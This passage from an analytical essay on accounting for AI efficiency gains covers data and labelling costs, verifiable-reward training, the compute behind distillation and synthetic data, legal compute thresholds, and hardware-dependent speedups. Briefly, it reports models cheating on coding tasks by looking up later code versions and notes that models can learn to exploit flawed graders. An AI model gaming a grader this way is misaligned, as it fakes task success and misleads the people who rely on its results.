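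In another respect, the method may overstate the cost because it assumes that a developer would replace every word. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $24 billion. The 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu would cost $2.1 billion, yet models trained on this filtered text scored higher on MMLU after equal amounts of training. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately ignored quality, so their figures measure the labour behind a corpus, not its quality.

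Their estimate does reveal a problem with applying growth accounting to AI. Growth accounting weights each input by its share of total cost. If data costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as training, it gets between 91% and 99.9% of the weight, but at the price developers paid for web text it gets almost none, even though the corpus and the model are the same. A data term weighted by price would therefore depend on copyright law and bargaining power as well as on how useful the text was.

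### Labels, guidelines and pipelines

A purchased label looks like an input on most of the five tests, because the thousandth label costs about as much as the first, each label applies only to its own item, and each adds a judgement that the corpus did not contain. A labelling guideline looks more like a method, because a team writes it once and raters can apply it to prompts written later.

A developer can measure the effect of a new labelling guideline by having the same raters relabel the same items under it, and the effect of extra labels by buying more under the old guideline. This works as long as both guidelines use the same standard for a good answer. If the new one changes that standard, for example by rewarding caution over completeness, a compute-equivalent gain no longer applies.

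Training environments combine reusable software with further inputs, and their classification depends on whether one considers a single application or many. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Within a single application, the copy is reusable software and each task is a further input. A developer who wants to train a model on a different application needs another copy, so across applications the copies are inputs too.

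An engineer's pipeline is research if people can use it to build other corpora; otherwise it is production. Penedo and colleagues' comparisons of filtering methods were research, because anyone building a web corpus can apply the results. Code that handles the column layout of one newspaper archive is production, because it only helps produce that archive's text.

An engineer can do both production and research while fixing a single fault. Barber and Denain describe models that cheated on coding tasks by looking up later versions of the code, which already contained the solution. Deleting the later versions from one task is production, while working out a check that removes them from every future task is research. A practical way to divide an engineer's time is to count work that would have to be repeated for the next corpus or environment as production and the rest as research.

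Analysts should classify labour by the work people do rather than by who employs them. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories were doing "substantially more in-housing", which means building environments with their own staff. An analyst who counts everyone on a laboratory's research payroll as a researcher would record more research effort when a task writer moved there from a supplier, even if the writer's work stayed the same.

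### Matching the workers with their output

Analysts can reasonably classify data workers as researchers or as producers of an input, but they must include or exclude the workers and the gains from their data together. If they count data workers as part of research effort, they must include those gains in the progress that the effort is meant to explain. If they count only people who develop methods, they must subtract the gains from data when they measure progress.

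Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 300 data workers, and its compute efficiency rises fourfold in a year, with better methods and better data each contributing a factor of two. An analyst can attribute the gain from methods to the 100 researchers, or the full gain to all 400 people. Attributing the full gain to the researchers alone overstates their productivity by a factor of two, and attributing only the gain from methods to all 400 people understates the group's productivity by the same factor.

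Forecasters need this match when they estimate the returns to research effort, meaning how much efficiency improves as cumulative effort grows. They work with growth rates, so leaving out data workers doesn't distort the estimate if data work and research grow at the same pace. If data work grows faster, counting only researchers understates the growth in effort and overstates the returns. Mercor's 70% growth is for only one supplier, so it isn't enough to tell whether data work is growing faster than research.

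Ho's estimate of 10× a year includes gains from better data, so the effort behind it should include the work of the contractors and environment builders who helped produce that data. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes existing models of automated AI research as relying on either research effort alone or research effort and experimental compute. A model that uses the 10× figure but measures effort by the number of researchers at the laboratories attributes the suppliers' work to those researchers.

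Some of what a laboratory buys as human data is the product of compute, so counting only the suppliers' workers would still leave out part of what goes into it. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, the computation needed to run models, as on salaries. These must be the salaries of its own staff, since payments to contractors take two-thirds of its revenue.

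### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Matching effort to output does not determine how to divide a gain that needed both a new method and new data. The hardest case is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check. OpenAI trained o1, the first reasoning model, this way on mathematics and coding problems.

In GRPO, a common algorithm of this type, the model makes several attempts at the same task. The grader gives each attempt a reward r, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

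advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

Training makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

The same set of tasks can therefore be useless for training a weak model, valuable for a better one and nearly useless for a stronger one. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, there is still a 27% chance (0.98^64) that all 64 attempts fail. One person suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

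A task's usefulness for training also depends on its grader. If a model can get full marks without solving the problem, more training teaches it to exploit the grader. Even a widely used set of tasks can have serious faults. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and that a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them.

As one of Byrnes's readers argued, the method and the problems were of little use without each other. Environments built before the algorithm existed would have been of some use as tests, or as a source of successful attempts for a model to imitate, but these are minor uses even now. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

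Suppose that the early reasoning models' gain of roughly 10× on some tests came entirely from this kind of training, and that neither the method nor the environments alone gave any gain (1×). An analyst who adds one and then the other would credit the entire 10× to whichever was added second. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' classifier received some credit in either order. The analyst could split the credit equally as a convention, but nothing in the experiment requires an equal split.

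A capable starting model was also necessary, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Pre-training compute and text therefore also contributed to the 10×.

An account can report this initial gain separately, as the joint result of the method and the environments. Later gains are easier to assign, because a developer can change the tasks or the algorithm alone. The account should also date each measured gain and describe the model, because the gain depends on which tasks the model can already solve. New tasks add most when the model has mastered the old ones, and by then a better algorithm can improve little on the old tasks.

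## Synthetic data, distillation and the compute spent on making data

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes the attempts it then learns from, so the developer spends compute to make part of the training data. Developers also spend compute on data when a teacher model writes, rewrites or grades text and a student model trains on the result. If a study counts only the compute used to train the student, it includes the benefit of the teacher's work but not the compute the teacher used, and the missing compute appears in the residual as an efficiency gain.

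### How compute becomes data

In ordinary training, a language model learns from one right answer at each position, the token that actually came next. A teacher can supply more. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, give the example of a sentence that begins "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful" and lacks its last word. Their teacher gave high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to a long tail of other sensible words. The student learns to match all of these probabilities by minimising

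L = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i.

Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's full output probabilities, so they train their own models on the text it generates. This is usually called distillation too, although Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the name inaccurate. Training on the text raises the same accounting problem as training on the probabilities.

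A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, and about six for each token it trains on. If the teacher has N_T parameters, the student has N_S, and the student makes one pass over D tokens of the teacher's text, then

generation ÷ student training = 2N_T·D ÷ 6N_S·D = N_T ÷ 3N_S

A teacher ten times the student's size uses 3.3 times as much compute to generate the text as the student uses to train on it. Keeping only one sample in ten raises the ratio to 33, while training the student for four passes over the text divides the ratio by four.

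The teacher's compute may or may not be counted, depending on when the teacher runs. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), distillation is now widely used in post-training the leading models, in several forms. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes its text before the student trains, so a developer might record the teacher's compute as data preparation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text during training and the teacher assesses it, so the teacher's compute is more likely to count as part of the run. Even if the two methods use similar amounts of teacher compute, their totals could differ greatly in an account that covers only the final run.

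### DistilBERT and its teacher

DistilBERT is a common historical example. Its teacher was BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned by filling in missing words. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI puts DistilBERT's training compute at about 3% of BERT's, or thirty to forty times less.

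The 3% figure may come from comparing DistilBERT with RoBERTa rather than with BERT, its teacher. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 GPUs for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours. They gave no figure for BERT but compared their run with RoBERTa's, which took 1,024 GPUs for a day, and 720 GPU-hours is 2.9% of that. RoBERTa is essentially BERT trained for longer on more text, so the saving relative to BERT would be smaller.

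Even if the 3% is right, it leaves out the training of BERT, which DistilBERT needed as its teacher. Training both took 103% of BERT's compute, so the first student saved no training compute, and it was slightly worse than BERT. It did need less compute to run and was 60% faster. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks savings of this kind are the main reason the compute needed to run a model of given quality has been falling by about 3× a year. He classes distillation as a data-related improvement and is less sure how much it has improved training efficiency.

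DistilBERT benefited from some of BERT's training compute through copied parameters rather than through data. Sanh and colleagues built DistilBERT by copying every other layer of BERT and then training the result. Starting from random parameters instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.7 points. Leaving out BERT's output probabilities lowered it by 3.0 points, and leaving out the ordinary objective of filling in missing words lowered it by only 0.3. Crediting DistilBERT's whole gain to better data would therefore miss the contribution of the copied parameters.

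Distillation also differs from a better optimiser because its gains apply only to capabilities that some teacher model already has. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho points out that distillation could let a smaller run match the resulting model, but would not let another run of 10^25 FLOP surpass it. A developer with a fivefold gain from distillation therefore can't multiply its largest compute budget by five and call the result effective compute.

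Ho's point is strongest when a small model imitates a larger one, but there are exceptions. In experiments described below, some students predicted text better than their teachers. Leading developers also distil their own models, and Ho sees some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. A model can even learn to reach in a few steps answers that used to require long reasoning, which may leave it more time for harder problems.

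### One student and several possible gains

Suppose training a student model takes 10^24 FLOP, and generating text for it with a teacher model takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the teacher took 10^25 FLOP, and ten students will learn from it. Without a teacher, training a model as good as the student would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Compute included | Total for one student | Gain over ordinary training |
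|---|---|---|
| Student's run | 1.0 × 10^24 | 5× |
| Student's run and generation | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.2× |
| Student's run, generation and a tenth of the teacher's training | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.3× |
| Student's run, generation and all of the teacher's training | 11.2 × 10^24 | 0.45× |

The student is equally good in every row. An analyst who sees only the student's training run finds a 5× gain, but a factor of 2.2 comes from omitting compute that appears in someone else's records. The other 2.3× is a real saving, made possible by sharing one teacher among ten students. With a single student, the project would have used more than twice the compute of ordinary training.

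These numbers would fit a teacher with ten times as many parameters as the student, trained on the same number of tokens. If the student made one pass over its data and the developer discarded none of the teacher's output, the teacher would have written 6% of the student's training tokens. If the teacher had written all of them, generation alone would have taken 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the gain in the second row would have been under 1.2×.

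### How to share a teacher's cost

Dividing the teacher's training equally among its students is simple, but the answer depends on how many there are. In the example, the gain with n students is

5 ÷ (1.2 + 10/n)

The gain is 0.8× with two students, passes 1× with three, and reaches 3.8× with a hundred. Nobody knows the final n until the developer stops using the teacher. An analyst who published a gain for the first student would have to raise it each time another appeared, even though the first student had not changed.

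Many teachers also serve customers, so an analyst could divide a teacher's training compute in proportion to use. If one student's data made up 1% of the teacher's total output, that student's share would be 10^23 FLOP and its gain 3.8×. This is a fairer way to count the student's compute, but it requires usage records that only the teacher's owner has. A company that buys a rival's outputs may not know the size of the rival's model, in which case it can't estimate the compute used to generate them either.

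A developer deciding whether to train one more student can ignore the teacher's training compute, because it is used whatever the developer decides, so 4.2× is the right figure. Someone asking how much compute the field needed to produce all ten students needs the total instead, which is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 5 × 10^25 with ordinary training. Calculating that total requires no rule for dividing the teacher's compute among the students. The analyst only has to avoid counting it twice, once for the teacher as a model in its own right and once as part of its students' compute.

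The right figure depends on the question, so a published account should separately list the compute used to train the student, generate the data and train the teacher. Readers can then add up the parts that apply, and later researchers can revise the number of students that share the teacher's training compute.

### When distillation repays its compute

Whether a teacher is worth its cost is partly an experimental question. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. Their estimate of the total cost, with the usual approximation for a forward pass, is

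total compute = 6N_S·D_S + a·2N_T·D_S + b·6N_T·D_T

where D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens on which the student and the teacher train. The switch a is 1 if the account includes the teacher's predictions for the student's text, and b is 1 if it includes the teacher's training. Otherwise they are 0.

Suppose a student model has 1 billion parameters, its teacher has 5 billion, and both are trained on 100 billion tokens. The student's run takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, the teacher's predictions 10^21 and the teacher's training 3 × 10^21. The total is 0.6 × 10^21 if none of the teacher's compute is counted, 1.6 × 10^21 if the teacher already exists but has to run again, and 4.6 × 10^21 if the developer trains it for this student alone. If the developer stores the predictions and reuses them for many students, each student's share of the prediction compute is small. The student's run and the teacher's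 training then add up to about 3.6 × 10^21, before the training is divided among the students.

When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, the best possible student always did worse than a model of the same size trained normally with the same total compute. They considered this unsurprising, because otherwise training a teacher first would work better than training directly on the objective. Distillation was more efficient only if a teacher already existed or had other uses, and only while the student's compute stayed below a limit that rose with the student's size. Beyond that limit, normal training did as well even when the teacher's compute was not counted. The fivefold gain in the worked example would therefore shrink if the developer gave both methods more compute.

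Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, and that past a certain point, lowering that loss made the student worse. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity between the two models, which leaves the student unable to imitate the teacher well. Adding compute to the teacher can therefore produce a worse student, so the teacher's FLOP can't be converted into the student's effective compute at a fixed rate.

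These results come from a clean but narrow setting. The teacher and student were trained on separate parts of the same web corpus, C4, and were evaluated by their loss on that kind of text. A teacher trained on private documents, or with reinforcement learning on mathematics, can pass on skills that the student's own corpus barely contains. Such a teacher might offset the compute used to train it sooner on a mathematics benchmark than the scaling law predicts, but the experiments don't test that case.

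### Synthetic text before and after pre-training

Distilling reasoning takes little text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Assuming two operations per parameter for each token, R1 could generate this text with about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 13,000 times as much. Counting the compute used to generate the text, but not to train R1, would hardly change the measured efficiency gain in this case.

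The size of the gain depends on the test. When DeepSeek's researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 86% of R1's score on MATH. On GPQA it scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1 and 25% for guessing. An analyst with only the MATH results would conclude that distillation had made almost all of R1's ability available for much less compute.

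In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho guesses that distillation gives a several-fold gain over a wider range of tests. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of its pipeline, so Ho treats 6× as an upper limit on the gain. He would also be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities. Distilled models may do worse outside the benchmarks their developers targeted, and OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

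The balance is different for pre-training because the quantities are much larger. Synthetic text can be made by having a model rewrite existing pages in varied wording. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters processes a trillion tokens and generates a trillion tokens of new versions, which takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on the new text takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a third as much. An analyst who counts only the training therefore omits most of the project's compute.

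Many later models can train on the rewritten corpus, which raises the same problem as a teacher model does, of how to divide the compute spent making it among the models that use it. Millidge argues that better data drove most software progress, and part of his evidence is Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text. To the extent that he is right, some of the progress credited to data required compute that efficiency estimates left out.

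### When choosing data costs more than it saves

Compute can also improve data without writing any. A developer who wants to fine-tune a model for a particular task can score a large pool of examples and train only on the best. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested whether this repays its cost. They looked for the subset S of a pool that gives the best performance within a total budget K:

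cost of training on S + cost of scoring every example in the pool ≤ K

The developer has to score every example in the pool, including the ones it rejects. Stricter selection therefore reduces the compute used for training but not the compute used for scoring.

Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on subsets of a pool of about 100 million tokens. They compared random selection with methods that use very different amounts of compute. BM25, a standard search formula, matches words in the examples to words in the target task. An embedding method uses a small model to compare their meanings. Perplexity methods run a language model over each example to measure how well it predicts the text. LESS, a gradient method, estimates how training on each example would change the model's loss on the task.

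Training a 7-billion-parameter model once on the whole pool takes about 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP by their count. The table compares the compute for training with the compute for scoring the pool, both for this model and for a 70-billion-parameter model. Perplexity and LESS used a 7-billion-parameter model for scoring in both cases.

| Selection method | Scoring cost (FLOP) | Share of one full pass, 7B model | Share of one full pass, 70B model |
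|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10^8 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Embedding | 4.4 × 10^16 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10^18 | 33% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10^18 | 176% | 16% |

For the smaller model, LESS uses more compute than training on all the data. With a fixed amount of training data and the compute for scoring ignored, LESS consistently came first. Once Yin and Rush counted all the compute, BM25 and the embedding method beat the two compute-heavy methods, perplexity and LESS, at 7 billion parameters and generally did so at 13 billion. Perplexity and LESS overtook them only at 70 billion. From fitted curves, Yin and Rush estimated that perplexity selection is worth its compute when the trained model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and gradient selection (LESS) when it is about 10 times the size.

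An efficiency study that recorded only training compute would therefore get the ranking of methods mostly wrong for small models. It would credit LESS with the largest gain from better data, even though a developer with a fixed budget would have got better results by selecting data with a word search.

Sharing computation across models also helps here, but the benefit grows slowly. A developer who fine-tunes many models from one data pool can calculate most of the gradient information once. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, LESS matched the most efficient alternatives after 10 tasks and beat them after 20.

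Yin and Rush studied fine-tuning, and their result doesn't carry over to pre-training filters. FineWeb's classifier took little compute compared with a single training run, and many developers have trained on the data it selected. A filter that used a full-sized language model to score every page would be closer to LESS in the compute it needs.

The best examples for a short training run may also differ from the best examples for a long one. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) presents a method that looks for the subset with the lowest expected loss after exactly C training steps, instead of assuming that the model trains until it stops improving. Anyone reporting a compute-equivalent gain for the selection would then need to state the training budget as well as the pool.

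### What the law counts as training compute

Lawmakers have had to settle some of these questions because several laws apply only to models above a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", and their providers have extra duties. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains which compute counts toward the threshold.

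The European Commission's guidelines contain two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To find out whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, the developer has to estimate its cumulative compute, which includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. This includes discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

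Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Developers may also leave out the training of a distillation teacher, the training of reward models, and research whose only benefit is what people learned from it. In the worked example, the European total is therefore 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to the 4.2× gain. If the developer had put the teacher's text online, the total would fall to 10^24 FLOP with no change in the model.

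Counting the compute spent on generation can put a model over the threshold. At nine times the scale of the example, the student's run takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but generation adds 1.8 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.08 × 10^25, which is above it. Both figures are close enough to the threshold that the error of up to 30% the Commission accepts in estimates could change the result.

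Under the rules, a developer who distils a model from a teacher does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher, but a developer who starts a model from existing weights has to count the compute that trained them. Sanh and colleagues did both with DistilBERT, which learned to imitate its teacher and also began with layers copied from it. The developer of a large model made this way would therefore have to count the teacher's training.

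An industry submission on the draft, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to exclude synthetic data from the compute total. It argued that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final corpus, and that isolating the compute used to generate the parts that do is technically infeasible. The Commission's rule on discarded samples avoids part of this difficulty, because a developer who counts everything generated for a model doesn't have to trace which samples were kept. The rule doesn't help with a dataset that a laboratory made years earlier for several models, and the guidelines' annex has no formula for dividing that compute among them.

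California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now has nearly the same definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) quotes it as including "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". That wording does not mention synthetic data or distillation. One could argue that writing training text is part of training a model, but the wording does not settle this explicitly, as the European guidelines do.

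| Rule | Threshold | Fine-tuning | Generating synthetic data | Training a distillation teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | Counts | Counts unless the data is public | Does not count |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Counts | Not named in the definition quoted | Not named in the definition quoted |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 operations | Counts | Not named in the definition quoted | Not named in the definition quoted |

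New York's original act, signed in December 2025, dealt with distillation differently. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar capabilities. Willkie (2025), summarising the bill before the governor signed it, adds that a distilled model had to cost more than $5 million in compute to be covered. The law thus covered student models based on their origin, without dividing the teacher's compute among them.

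The March 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause. A student model now meets the threshold only if its own compute reaches 10^26 operations, however capable its teacher was. If distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, as Ho guesses, a company could use the outputs of a model just above the threshold to train a student that keeps much of that model's ability but stays well below the threshold.

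## Improvements that depend on hardware or on the scale of training

Legal thresholds for training compute are based on the number of operations, so running the same operations faster does not bring a developer closer to them. Efficiency studies based on FLOP also leave out speed, while studies based on time or money include it. The unit therefore determines whether much engineering work counts as algorithmic progress, as hardware progress or not at all.

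### Operations, time and money

One equation connects the three units:

cost = p × C ÷ (P × U)

C is the training compute, P is a chip's peak number of operations per second, U is utilisation (the share of that peak the run achieves) and p is the price of one chip for one second. Better training methods reduce C, better chips raise P, and engineers raise U by keeping the chips busy. A FLOP-based study measures only the change in C. Chip time also depends on P and U, and the dollar cost depends on all four.

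*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives figures for training GPT-2 and nanochat. GPT-2 took 32 Google chips for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip-hour, and nanochat took eight Nvidia chips for three hours, at about $3 per chip-hour. The cost fell roughly 600-fold because chip-hours fell 224-fold and the hourly price fell 2.6-fold. These figures don't show how much the number of operations fell, because the newer chips perform more operations per hour.

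*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) saves time but not FLOP. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares the tokens of a text with one another. The standard program writes the whole table of comparisons to the GPU's main memory and then reads it back, and moving this data takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention splits the table into blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip and never stores the whole table. It recomputes the table when training needs it again to adjust the parameters.

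On a medium-sized GPT-2, the recomputation raised the operation count for attention from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The gain is 5.7× in time but 0.89×, a small loss, in operations. The 6ND estimate does not change, because it depends only on parameters and tokens. The speedup on a whole training run also depended on the program being replaced. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as common implementations, but beat a record-setting BERT run by only 15%.

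A FLOP-based study can still capture some of FlashAttention's benefit indirectly. FlashAttention made longer contexts practical, and models that see more context predict the next token better. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated in 2024 that longer contexts may have lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

Engineers also have to redo this work as chips change. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the matrix multiplications in attention run so efficiently that other steps can delay them. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) reorganised those steps and increased speed by an average of 7.3%, although one of the four kinds of computation they tested became 1.5% slower.

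Lower-precision arithmetic needs both new chips and new training methods. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so a chip can process such numbers quickly, but rounding errors can spoil the training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how a model with 12 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens using Nvidia's four-bit format. The developers kept the most sensitive layers in higher precision and used a mathematical transform to deal with extreme values. They also rounded some numbers up or down at random so that the errors would average out. The 6ND formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for this run, the same as for 16-bit arithmetic.

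| Change | Operations | Chip time | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that needs fewer steps | Gain | Gain, unless each step is slower | Gain, unless each step is slower |
| FlashAttention | No change or a slight loss | Gain | Gain |
| Four-bit training on new chips | No change | Gain | Gain, unless the chips cost too much |
| Lower rental price | No change | No change | Gain |

### Utilisation and double counting

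Someone who mixes these units can count one improvement twice. Byrnes suspects this happened in Amodei's estimate of 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. He finds even 3,000× implausible for algorithms alone, and gives an example of how the estimate might have become too high. In his example, a company trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The connections between the chips become a bottleneck and utilisation drops to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone at the company could reasonably call this fix a 1.5× gain.

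Suppose the company went from 10,000 chips to 20,000. Its compute was equivalent to 6,000 chips working at full speed before the purchase, 8,000 after it and 12,000 after the repair, so it doubled overall. An analyst who multiplies the doubling in chips by the 1.5× gain from the repair gets 3×, which is too high. An analyst who credits the engineers with 1.5× must credit the new chips with only 1.33×, the increase they brought before the repair.

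Studies based on 6ND avoid the mistake because the operations a run completed already reflect the repair. An analyst can make the mistake by taking an efficiency gain from a laboratory's cost accounts and multiplying it by growth in FLOP. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei wrote that new generations of hardware have the same effect as better methods. He also noted that his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year left out hardware and efficiency. If his 4× includes them, an analyst can multiply it by growth in spending but not by growth in training compute.

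Byrnes's other example is a laboratory that buys chips with fast low-precision arithmetic and adapts its software to use them, which cuts its costs by a factor of 1.3. He would count this as a hardware improvement, since an outsider sees only a switch to chips that do more operations per dollar. The Nvidia work suggests that this classification is too simple, because the chips' extra speed is of little use until someone makes training stable at low precision. Even so, a count of operations already includes the extra speed, so adding the 1.3× as an algorithmic gain would count it twice.

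Byrnes says he remains confused about what Amodei meant, so the claim of double counting is a guess about one estimate. His argument that hardware-specific tuning has limits is firmer. He thinks such tuning could yield perhaps 20× over a careless first implementation, and 3× over one that engineers have worked on for months. A company at 40% utilisation can gain at most 2.5× by raising it.

### The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

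The boundary between algorithms and data quantity raises a similar accounting problem. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any additional compute for larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives their rule as parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Chinchilla's developers found that the two should grow at nearly the same rate. A developer who switches from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's trains a smaller model on more text, with the same architecture and compute.

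To estimate the gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's, the researchers assumed that Chinchilla's scaling law was correct. They predicted the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule with a given amount of compute, then calculated how much compute a model that follows Chinchilla's rule would need to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, the first amount is 3.7 times the second, and they count this saving as algorithmic progress.

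The calculation uses the original constants of Chinchilla's law, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the same method gives about 2.4×, a figure the paper does not report. The budget would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, compared with 10 billion parameters and 209 billion tokens under the corrected law.

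The saving also depends heavily on scale. The paper's formula gives 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and 46× at 10^25. The field abandoned Kaplan's rule, and nobody is known to have followed it at 10^25 FLOP, so the 46× compares real models with hypothetical ones. Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation but stopped at PaLM, a Google model from 2022, because they doubted that anyone would have trained GPT-4 without a better rule. Their saving rises from 1.75× at GPT-2's scale to 4× at PaLM's. Byrnes thinks the dependence on scale partly explains why the correction took until 2022, because the error did little harm in smaller runs and finding it took many expensive ones.

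Chinchilla's rule resembles an algorithm in that it applies to new text, can be reused freely and adds no information. But following it in this example takes nearly five times as many tokens, which are easy to find in English web pages but may be impossible to find for a rare language or a specialised subject. Counting the saving as algorithmic is reasonable where text is plentiful. An account that does so and also has a term for data quantity must leave the extra tokens out of that term to avoid counting the saving twice, as with repaired utilisation.

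### The LSTM and transformer experiments

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that a second improvement, the move from LSTMs to transformers, grows with scale and matters far more. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained every model on passages of 128 tokens, using 40 tokens per parameter. To keep the comparison fair, they tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture at 11 sizes and fitted a rule for the sizes in between.

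They then took the lowest loss that each architecture reached at each level of compute and fitted

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. A transformer built in the style of 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, which suggests that most later refinements hardly changed the slope.

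Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain of the modern transformer over the LSTM:

gain = k × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k × C^0.39

Here C is the transformer's compute, and k is a constant that depends on the two values of A. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. With the published constants, the gain is about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and about 3,600× at 1.3 × 10^22. The paper's total is 3,360×, and rounding in the exponents can explain the difference. This total is the product of 352× from replacing the LSTM with a 2017-style transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, 3.7× from Chinchilla's rule, and 2.6× from refinements that help about equally at every scale.

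The 352× figure is extrapolated to a scale some 65,000 times larger than the largest transformer run, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND approximation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho objects that the effect of scale may itself change with scale. The two lines could converge or move further apart beyond the range of the experiments, and the small runs would not show it.

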